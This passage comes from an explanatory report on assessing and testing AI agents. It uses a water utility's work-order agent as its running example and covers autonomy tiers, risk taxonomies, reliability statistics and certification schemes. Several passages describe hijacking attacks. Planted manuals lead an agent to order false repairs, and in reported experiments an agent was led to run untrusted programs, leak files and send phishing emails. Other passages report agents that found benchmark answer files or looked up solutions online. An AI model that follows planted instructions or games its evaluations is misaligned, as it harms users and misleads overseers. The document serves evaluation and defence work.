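An agent's tier depends on how people supervise it in practice as well as on its settings. An agent that waits for a person's approval before each step is at T2 according to its settings, but if the log shows staff approving everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify it as T3. One test is to insert proposals that are wrong but harmless, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. This idea comes from an autonomy taxonomy that an MLCommons working group on finance circulated in May 2026. It also adds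 six notes to the tier, on matters such as how sensitive the agent's data is, whether its actions can be reversed, and how many people they affect.

Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading records (A1) to creating other agents or giving them credentials (A12). Each profile lists which classes the agent may and may not use. This scale was built for banks and fits a water utility badly. Opening a ticket belongs to class A5, which Hsu and colleagues rate as reversible. A work order is a kind of ticket, but it can end with a crew draining a main. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that experts in other fields would have to adapt the details, and the utility should classify its work orders by what crews do with them.

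The last two parts of the description are the agent's operating domain and its controls. The draft lists 52 uses in finance, from mortgage origination to trade surveillance, so a utility would have to write its own list. It also catalogues 55 controls in six layers, which include the model, its tools and the surrounding environment.

Together, the four parts make a claim narrow enough for a test to refute. In one of the draft's examples, an agent at T2 reviews alerts about possible financial crime. It may read case files, analyse them, draft a narrative and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, contact a customer or file a report with a regulator. The claim covers two patterns of suspicious transactions and excludes others, including terrorist financing. It expires after a month, or sooner if anything important changes.

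### Naming and rating the harms

A utility can look for harms it has overlooked by checking a risk taxonomy, a published classification of things that can go wrong. A common vocabulary for actions doesn't help with this. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), at least 74 such taxonomies exist, and almost all of them name risks without showing how to test for them. The paper's own taxonomy, from the auditing company Eticas, has ten categories, including one for agents, and 70 active subcategories.

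The taxonomy separates each risk from the mechanisms that can cause it. At the utility, the risk might be a needless repair, and two of its mechanisms might be an altered manual and a faulty sensor, which need different tests. If an auditor lists a mechanism but has no test for it, the entry has a blank, which is easier to notice than a risk that nobody wrote down.

The auditor converts each test result into a severity from 0 to 5, and the worst severity sets a grade from A to E. Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate this with published results for an early version of GPT-4, which was tested on whether it would reveal an email address in its working text. It never did so when simply asked, but it revealed the address in 51% of trials after seeing one example of such a disclosure and in 84% after three. These rates received severities of 1, 4 and 5, so the grade was E. Averaging them to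 45% would have hidden the main finding, that the model reliably withheld the address only when the request came without examples.

The thresholds involve judgement. Severity 5 requires a disclosure rate of 60% when the address came from the conversation, but only 30% when the model memorised it during training, because the person concerned does not know it is exposed. Eticas has published its thresholds for this example, calling them a first calibration, but keeps most of the others private. Outsiders can therefore use its vocabulary but cannot reproduce most of its grades.

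### Recording how strong the evidence is

Two profiles can make the same claim on very different evidence. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. At Level 1, an organisation compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without testing the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Each of the four parts of the description gets its own level, and the lowest is the profile's overall level. The utility has tested its agent's permissions but has assessed the agent's autonomy only from the configuration. Its profile is therefore at Level 1 overall, even if the other three parts reach Level 2.

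Hsu and colleagues also set "floors", conditions that the agent must meet however well it does elsewhere. For the financial-crime agent, one floor is that it must not invent facts in a narrative. If the agent fails any floor, the bank cannot issue the profile.

A buyer needs some evidence before there is a deployment to profile. The *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder*, another MLCommons project, is meant to supply it. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, would grade a product separately for each task, such as booking flights, and the product would have to pass each rung before anyone tested it on the next:

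| Rung | What the product has shown |
|---|---|
| R0 | Research results suggest that it may be able to do the task |
| R1 | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
| R2 | It stays within its intended tasks |
| R3 | It protects confidential information, accepts the user's control, and copes with unusual circumstances |
| R4 | It resists attack and misuse |
| R5 | It is predictable, explains its actions and meets the remaining requirements |

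This order saves effort, because an agent that cannot do the job does not need a security assessment. However, a product can reach R3 without having been shown to resist an altered manual, because resistance to attacks is tested at R4. An R3 grade therefore does not show a utility that its agent can safely read outside documents.

MLCommons and partner organisations would build and maintain the tests, but so far the ladder is mostly a plan. In December 2025, McGregor and colleagues knew of no benchmark above R0 that met their standards. Of the four trial tasks they looked at, research scores for flight booking, retail orders and phone support were too low to justify building an R1 test, while scores for running a vending-machine business were perhaps high enough. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these results are better evidence of how few suitable tests existed than of what agents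 can do now.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades how much people can find out about a system. It has separate scales, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a manual is enough for level 1. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, a user can ask what it would do in a given situation. Designers can use the scales to specify a new system, and assessors can use them to grade an existing one.

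The utility might want level 3 for technicians, so that they can question an odd work order, and a higher level for accident investigators. Level 3 is harder to reach with a language model than it looks. The model will produce a fluent reason for any order, but the standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of an action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that a model's written reasoning may not be a faithful explanation of what the agent did. A record of the sensor reading and the manual page that the agent used would help the technician more.

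### Limiting the risk in advance

Singapore's framework mainly concerns the limits an organisation sets before an agent acts. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, and the digital ministry (MDDI) called it the first of its kind in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, as Conventus Law points out.

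IMDA separates the factors that make a failure worse from those that make one more likely. A failure is worse if the agent works where errors have serious consequences, can see sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. It is more likely if the agent plans its own steps, has a complex task, reads outside material, comes from a vendor who reveals little, or works with other agents. The utility could use these factors to make a first estimate of risk before it has test results. Reading suppliers' manuals would make a failure more likely, and the crews' physical work would make one worse.

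The framework then recommends limits on the agent's access, autonomy and area of impact. Under the rule of least privilege, the agent should have only the access its task requires. It should follow a set procedure where one exists and run in a contained environment, and staff should be able to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced in software over instructions in a prompt.

In addition to these limits, the agent needs human approval at checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Users can add their own checkpoints. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, and the action should not go ahead if no approver is available. Checkpoints should be chosen carefully because reviewers have limited attention. At five minutes per order, an engineer would need almost 17 hours to review all 200 of the utility's weekly orders, but less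 than two hours to review only the 20 that shut down a pump.

One of IMDA's case studies shows such a scheme in use. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent for its own IT requests and scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate.

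This arrangement is sensible, but it relies on the agent to sort requests correctly, because the agent itself reads each one and decides how urgent and complex it is. "Access requests" are handled automatically and "permission modifications" are forbidden, but a request could easily be worded to look like either. The limit is firm only if the agent's account cannot make the forbidden changes, however the agent classifies the request.

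### What developers disclose

An organisation that buys an agent can write some of the risk profile itself but needs the developer to supply much of the rest, including what tests the developer ran and how the product resists attack. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this information is public. They chose 30 prominent general-purpose agents (12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows) and looked for 45 pieces of information about each, as of 31 December 2025.

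No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). For the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, the share was 56% (135 of 240 entries).

| Disclosure | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Some documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

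The gaps were largest among business platforms, which are probably where the utility would look for an agent. For these platforms, 66% of the safety fields were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot's agent platform, for example, had compliance certificates and had undergone penetration testing, but the researchers found no published method or results. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Even for well-documented products, most of the documentation covered the underlying model. Only four agents had a system card, or published safety report, about the agent itself, although the paper gives the number as two elsewhere.

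A blank field means the researchers found nothing public. They did not test the agents, and a company may have run tests that it keeps private. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers offered substantive comments. The counts are nearly a year old, and the selection excludes agents built for one industry, so the utility's own product would not have qualified. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information on capabilities and little on safety. Because it selected agents differently, comparing the two editions cannot show whether disclosure is improving.

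As a buyer, the utility has more leverage than a researcher because it can ask for the missing information before it signs a contract. If the vendor refuses, IMDA suggests choosing another product or giving the agent a narrower job.

### Whether one score can stand for the profile

A manager with sixty agents would like one number for each. The schemes described so far produce several, and they measure different things:

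| Grade | What it measures | Who assigns it | A higher grade means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier, T0 to T4 (Hsu and colleagues) | How much the agent does alone | The organisation using it | More independence |
| Assurance level, 1 to 3 (same draft) | Strength of the evidence | The organisation, or an assessor at Level 3 | Better evidence |
| Maturity rung, R0 to R5 (McGregor and colleagues) | What a product has shown on one task | MLCommons and partners | A more dependable product |
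| Transparency level, 0 to 5 (IEEE 7001) | What one group of people can find out | Designer or assessor | More transparency |
| Severity, 0 to 5 (Galdon Clavell and colleagues) | How badly the system did on a test | Auditor | A worse result |

Averaging these ratings would be meaningless because a 5 is the best result on one scale and the worst on another, and a higher autonomy tier is not good or bad in itself. A high assurance level also doesn't mean that an agent is safe, since an independent assessor can find excellent evidence for a claim about very dangerous work.

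Combining harms on a single scale also loses information the utility needs. Suppose false manuals lead to 40 needless seal replacements a year at $500 each, and once in fifty years a badly throttled pump bursts a main, costing $1 million. Multiplying frequency by cost gives $20,000 a year for each. The utility might reasonably tolerate the needless replacements and reduce them through better checks, but a burst main calls for a firm barrier.

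In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international body that monitors the financial system, MLCommons also argues that assurance has to specify a context, a set of actions and a set of controls, and that a single unbounded claim that a system is "safe" is less useful. MLCommons develops benchmarks and would benefit if regulators adopted this approach, but the argument holds up regardless of who makes it.

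A simple grade still helps reviewers decide what to look at first. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, according to IMDA. The lowest get a light review, the middle ones a fuller impact assessment, and the highest an architecture review, with testing where appropriate. A wrong grade then only misdirects some effort, as long as somebody reads the full profile before the agent gets more power. If the cover has to show a single grade, the worst result is safer to use than the average.

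### Why a profile may not carry over

Suppose a neighbouring utility buys the same agent, with the same model and prompt, and asks for a copy of the finished profile. At the first utility, most stations have a standby pump, so an order to shut down a healthy pump wastes a crew's morning. Many of the neighbour's stations have only one pump, so the same order would cut off the water. The chance of a false order may be the same at both utilities, but the severity is much higher at the second.

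The likelihood can also differ. The neighbour might let its agent search the open web for manuals, which gives an attacker many more ways in, or its asset register might contain duplicate pump numbers. For these reasons, Hsu and colleagues attach each profile to a deployment. They consider a vendor's assessment useful evidence for a profile but never a substitute for one. Tests in a shared reference environment would make agents easier to compare across organisations, but would resemble each organisation's real conditions less closely.

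The same reasoning applies to a single deployment over time. Under the draft, a profile would ordinarily become void if the agent gained a tool that allows more serious actions, lost a critical control, or received a model update that could alter tested behaviour. The utility could not work with this rule if it were applied too strictly, because suppliers revise their manuals constantly and each revision could affect what the agent does. IMDA suggests matching the review to the change, with a light check for a reworded prompt and a full review for a new model. The utility could treat a revised manual from an approved supplier as routine and repeat the altered-manual test when it adds a new supplier.

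Organisations that run hundreds of agents on one platform cannot profile each from scratch. Hsu and colleagues propose a baseline profile for the platform, covering limits that its software imposes on every agent, such as a ceiling on autonomy. Each agent's profile would refer to the baseline. This saves work, but one failure of the platform's limits would invalidate every profile that depends on them. The baseline also covers only containment, so it doesn't show whether an agent orders the right repairs.

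Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works in practice. The draft's first milestone is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words. Its backers still have to find out how consistently reviewers would classify an agent's autonomy. The neighbouring utility could reuse the results of the altered-manual test if its model, prompt and tools are the same, but it would have to write its own entries for permissions, harms, safeguards and remaining risk.

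## Testing whether an agent behaves reliably

In a behavioural test, testers give an agent tasks under controlled conditions and record what it does. In one such test, already included in the utility's risk profile, the agent acted on three of 50 altered manuals. The utility also needs to know how often the agent gets ordinary maintenance right, and whether it would do the same thing if given the same job again next week.

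### The steps of a behavioural test

The tester starts by writing down which outcomes are acceptable and which are forbidden. If a sensor on pump 14 shows the vibration typical of a worn bearing, an order to replace the bearing is acceptable, and an order to inspect it first may be too. An order for pump 41 is forbidden, as is any order that shuts down pump 14 while its standby is out of service. The tester needs both lists because an agent can break a rule while completing its task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline agent that changes the right booking but skips the identity check. This does no harm if the caller is the real customer, but it would also let an impostor change the booking.

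The agent then needs a test environment where its actions have no real consequences. For the utility, this means a copy of the work-order system, the asset register and the stock list, with a simulated sensor feed and real manuals. The copy should include the original's faults, such as missing readings and outdated stock counts, because an agent that does well on tidy data may do badly on real data. The software also has to restore the same starting state before every trial. Otherwise, an order left over from one trial can change what the agent does in the next.

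The tester runs each task several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. This happens even at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words, because rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can change the result.

To grade a trial, a program can compare the final state of the work-order system with the list of acceptable outcomes. This is quick and requires little judgement, but it would miss an agent that sent a crew to the wrong pump and cancelled the order ten minutes later. To catch that, the tester has to grade the trace, which is the full record of the agent's tool calls and messages. Programs can check a trace for simple violations, and testers often use another language model for anything that needs judgement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance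 from an AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation encourages evaluators to focus on whatever is easy to score.

Finally, the tester reports the number of tasks, runs and failures, the exact versions used, and the uncertainty. Three failures in 50 trials is a rate of 6%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. The profile should give this range next to the 6%.

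### Guidance from Australia and the United States

Australia has turned several of these steps into requirements for its government agencies. In an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard, the Australian Government sets four testing criteria:

| Criterion | What agencies must test | What this could mean at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| AGT.6.1 | Robustness against unexpected inputs, including whether the agent stays within its constraints and how often it completes its tasks | Does the agent still order the right repair when a sensor reading is missing? |
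| AGT.6.2 | The agent's use of tools | Does it query the right database, and with the right pump number? |
| AGT.6.3 | The agent's interaction with its environment, meaning the systems, data and rules around it | Does it respect a ban on shutting down both pumps at a station? |
| AGT.6.4 | The agent's use of memory | Does it remember that a crew replaced the bearing last week? |

Testing tools separately is useful because different faults can produce the same wrong order. An agent that searches the wrong database needs a different repair from one that searches the right database for the wrong pump. Under the main standard, the Australian Government also requires people to check that the test itself is correct, consistent and complete, and to test human control and logging.

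These criteria specify what an agency should examine, but not how many trials to run or what score counts as a pass. An agency that ran every task once and found a success rate of 70% would have measured the success rate, as AGT.6.1 requires.

The nearest American equivalent is a draft called AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. In July, the international network based its own guidance on the draft but excluded tests of agents.

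Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the researchers behind the agent reliability study, says the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with reworded instructions, deliberate faults and a check on the agent's own confidence. They are recommending their own methods, but a single run of each task cannot show whether the agent would succeed again.

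### How many trials are enough

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds *k* times in a row is *p*ᵏ. An agent that gets a job right 90% of the time will get it right eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If each of the utility's orders has a 98% chance of being right, a week of 200 orders will contain four wrong ones on average, and the chance of a week with none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2%.

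Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts, while pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once. For the agent with a 90% success rate, pass^8 is 43% and pass@8 is 99.999999%. Pass@8 is relevant if somebody can pick the best of eight drafts, but not if a crew acts on the one order it receives.

Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. Suppose the utility requires fewer than one wrong pump per 1,000 orders, and the agent makes no mistakes in *n* trials. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999ⁿ. To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which requires *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or at least 2,995 trials. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the same number.

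| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Equivalent in the utility's orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Nearly 3 years |

A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because someone who keeps adding trials until the results meet the pass criterion will eventually pass an agent that should have failed.

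The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the utility's altered-manual test, which allowed one failure in 50. An agent that acts on 6% of altered manuals would pass about 19% of the time by luck, and one that acts on 1% would fail about 9% of the time. Even a perfect score would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the agent's failure rate was below 5.8%.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

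One agent can be much more usable than another with the same success rate. The first might always succeed on nine kinds of job and always fail on the tenth, while the second fails one time in ten on every kind. A utility using the first agent could give the tenth kind of job to an engineer, but this wouldn't work with the second because it could fail on any kind of job.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their study to measure these differences. They looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making judge reliability, and chose four dimensions: consistency (does the agent do the same thing each time?), robustness (does it cope with changed conditions?), predictability (can it predict its own errors?) and safety (how bad are its failures?). They excluded deliberate attacks. Their twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

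| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's (Levenshtein distance) |
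| | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar measures |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
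| | Discrimination | The share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each task with one, weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

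The agent that always fails the same kind of job scores 1 on outcome consistency, and the one that can fail on any kind of job scores 0.64. With only a few runs, the formula overstates how consistent erratic agents are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave out safety because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They calculate safety separately by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1.

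They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest were Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes records in a database.

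Each model attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each instruction five ways, gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, and changed date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to check the traces for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dimensions moved differently:

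- *Consistency* stayed modest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so.
- *Robustness* was high for tool failures and changed formats. Rewording an instruction caused more trouble, and how much varied widely between models.
- *Predictability* improved in one respect. Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they had hardly improved at telling which answers were wrong, and some had got worse.
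- *Safety* improved, with the newest models breaking fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that agents with very different accuracy can be almost equally consistent. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.77 for consistency, while another succeeded on 27.6% and scored 0.76. The most accurate agent also scored 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. If the utility asked such an agent to flag the orders it was unsure about, the flags would be little better than guesses.

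Reliability rose with capability, but unevenly, and the overall score is a poor guide to how much. The overall score ranges from 0.69 for the least accurate agent to 0.87 for one of the most accurate. Much of that difference comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84. The Brier score also partly measures accuracy, since an agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a score equal to its success rate. Some of the apparent gain in reliability is therefore higher accuracy being counted a second time. This makes the weak progress on consistency a firmer finding than the trend in the overall score, which also has no natural unit for comparison with accuracy.

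The high scores for coping with tool failures also deserve some caution. In the study's published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiments followed this pseudocode, the agent would have faced a lasting failure on only about 2% of calls. At the utility, a sensor feed might be down all afternoon, and a few retries would not fix that.

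Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so better models have not yet made separate measures of reliability unnecessary. They accept that a perfect agent would not need such measures, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool. It is plainly desirable for work orders. The study's main weakness is that it uses only two benchmarks, each with one set of program code around the models. It also covers models only up to May 2026, so later models need their own tests.

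### What breaks the figures

The calculation of 2,995 trials assumes that the trials are independent. A tester might instead run 599 tasks five times each. If the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the repeats add no information, and success on all 599 tasks rules out only a failure rate above 1 in 200. If repeats of a task have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or three, leaving the equivalent of about 1,000 independent trials. A tester should therefore use most of the trials on different tasks to show that failures are rare, but needs repeats to measure consistency.

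Correlation between errors also affects the estimate for a working week. Errors at the utility would often occur together, as when one false sentence in a manual led to forty needless orders. At the same average error rate, the share of weeks without a mistake would therefore be higher than 0.98²⁰⁰, but some weeks would be much worse.

A more basic problem is that the test may contain the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of jobs on common pumps and 5% of jobs on an old model. If the old model makes up 2% of the test but 10% of the real work, the test will show a failure rate of about 0.2%, while the real rate is about 0.6%. More trials with the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that agent rankings and deployment decisions can depend on the sample of tasks, the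 mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. Randomly sampling past work orders would help the utility, but the sample would not represent an attacker, who deliberately chooses the hardest cases.

Graders make mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' accuracy and made almost all of them look more predictable, since a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent appear overconfident. Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. In 3,000 trials of an agent that fails once in 1,000, a grader that wrongly fails 1% of good orders will report about 30 false failures alongside three real ones. A grader that misses a fifth of real failures is harder to notice. With that grader, 2,995 trials without a reported failure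 rule out only failure rates above 1 in 800.

An agent may also find the answers instead of working them out. When the Princeton researchers examined their own setup for GAIA, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers. File names revealed which benchmark it was, and some agents went straight to websites that had published the answers. The researchers fixed all three problems. They also found that missing software had lowered scores by causing agents to fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet.

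NIST found similar behaviour in its own tests on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. GPT-5 found solutions online in three instances, and another OpenAI model, o3, did so in one. A reviewer who reads only a few traces can easily miss something this rare, so NIST recommends using AI tools to search all of them. Another remedy is to keep the test items secret. Defense One (2026) reported in July that NIST had started a voluntary programme that gives models unseen data, although the programme begins with image analysis. The utility can write private tasks from its own records, but it should not give the vendor the whole set, because the vendor could tune the agent to it. Secrecy does not solve the separate problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

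Finally, the vendor might replace the model during the 15 weeks the utility would need to collect 2,995 results from live work. The utility can rerun a smaller set of tasks after each update, but a small set detects only large changes. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, a set of 299 tasks would still produce no failures about 22% of the time.

### Trust certificates from simulated work

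Tuan and Sanyal generate test scenarios from an industry's rules. They propose that an agent work through these scenarios in simulation and that its results go into a digitally signed "trust certificate", which would serve as a permit to deploy it.

The certificate applies within an "operational envelope", which has five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and its level of autonomy. A run complies only if every step stays inside the envelope. At the utility, an agent that changed a pump setting and then restored it would fail, even if the final state was correct.

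The share of scenarios that the agent passes determines one of three verdicts:

| Pass rate | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Approved | The agent may go into use |
| At least 80% but below 95% | Conditional | An authorised person must review it first |
| Below 80% | Rejected | The software blocks deployment |

The certificate also records the scenarios, the results and the date. It expires after a set period, applies to one agent only, and becomes invalid if the agent's code, the model or the description of the industry's rules changes. These limits are the most useful part of the proposal because they stop a vendor from using an old result to sell a new version.

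The pilot mainly tested ways of writing scenarios. To see whether the scenarios could expose a bad agent, Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. Their method produced a suitable scenario for 55% of the faults and detected 40% of the faults when the agents ran. Giving a language model extracts from the same rules detected 57%, the best result, though the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. When they repeated the experiment with scenarios written by two other models, their method detected 51% and 56%. Because these tests miss around half of the planted faults, a utility should not place much trust in an approval based on them.

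No agent in the pilot reached the 95% needed for approval. The pilot also could not have produced a valid certificate under the proposal's own rules, because these require scenarios that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, and even the best method covered fewer than half. The software that would run the simulations and block rejected agents was still a proposed design. Tuan and Sanyal describe both thresholds as illustrative and have not compared them with rates of real incidents. In the main experiment, the same model wrote the scenarios and judged them. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

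The verdict rule has problems that more data would not fix. It counts every failure equally, so an agent could fail 5% of the scenarios, all of them involving dangerous orders, and still be approved. If the scenarios resembled ordinary work, a 95% pass rate would mean ten bad orders a week at the utility. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the test. An agent that passes 19 of 20 scenarios gets the same verdict as one that passes 1,900 of 2,000, but the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate extends down to 75% for the first agent and 94% for the second. A better rule would apply the threshold to the lower end of the interval and reject any agent that commits a forbidden act, like the floors Hsu and colleagues set for banks.

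### Who should set the pass mark

Both groups would set stricter requirements for agents that act without supervision. Tuan and Sanyal would require more test scenarios and a higher pass rate at each higher level of autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial into real use. They note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Neither group bases its numbers on the harm a failure would cause.

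That derivation needs information that the vendor and the tester usually lack. The tester can report that the agent picks the wrong pump once in 1,000 orders, but the utility knows which stations have no standby pump. However, the utility wants the agent to pass, and some of the harm would fall on crews and customers who have no say. The utility should therefore set the pass mark by itself only for failures that would cost it money and harm nobody else. For failures that could injure workers or cut off water, a regulator should set the pass mark, or the utility should at least agree it with the people at risk. A standards body is better placed to set the form of the claim: the unit of failure, the confidence level, and the rule that nobody changes the pass mark after seeing the results.

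Starting from the harm also shows when testing alone cannot meet the requirement. The utility's agent issues about 10,400 orders a year. If the utility will tolerate one shutdown of the wrong pump a year, the agent may make that mistake no more than once in 10,400 orders. Showing this would take about 31,000 trials without a failure. If a separate program checks each order against the sensor readings and stops nine out of ten such mistakes, the agent may make the mistake up to once in 1,040 orders, which takes about 3,100 trials to show. Testing the program takes far fewer trials. If it stops all of 29 realistic wrong orders, the utility can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of them.

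## Testing whether an agent can be hijacked

These calculations treat mistakes as accidents. Someone who wants the utility's agent to shut down a healthy pump will search for a sentence that makes it do so, then use that sentence every time. A hijacking test therefore has to imitate an attacker. Researchers often call hijacking "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read later. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent.

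### Why outside text can redirect an agent

A language model takes in its input as one sequence of text. When the utility's agent plans a work order, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the utility's request, sensor readings and several pages of a supplier's manual. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces hijacking to this mixture of trusted instructions and untrusted data.

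Programmers of conventional software can prevent the same problem by sending a user's input to a database in a slot whose contents the database never runs as a command. Mostafavi (2026) argues in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that agents have no such slot, because they use natural language for data, program logic and communication. A model can read a hostile sentence and ignore it, so Mostafavi exaggerates in describing all untrusted text as executable code, but this is less reliable than the database slot, which works every time.

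Developers train models to prioritise instructions from some sources over others, so that a command in an email counts for less than one from the user. NIST's January request for information (Federal Register, 2026) lists this "instruction hierarchy" among the newer defences. The hierarchy is less useful against the false sentence about seals, because a maintenance manual consists largely of instructions the agent should follow.

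Attackers can exploit the weakness in commercial products too. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything.

### CAISI's experiments in January 2025

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each scenario, while doing a legitimate task, the agent encounters data containing an attack that directs it to do a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

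The researchers added three kinds of harm to the framework: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out a user's files in bulk, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. They could often make the agent do all three.

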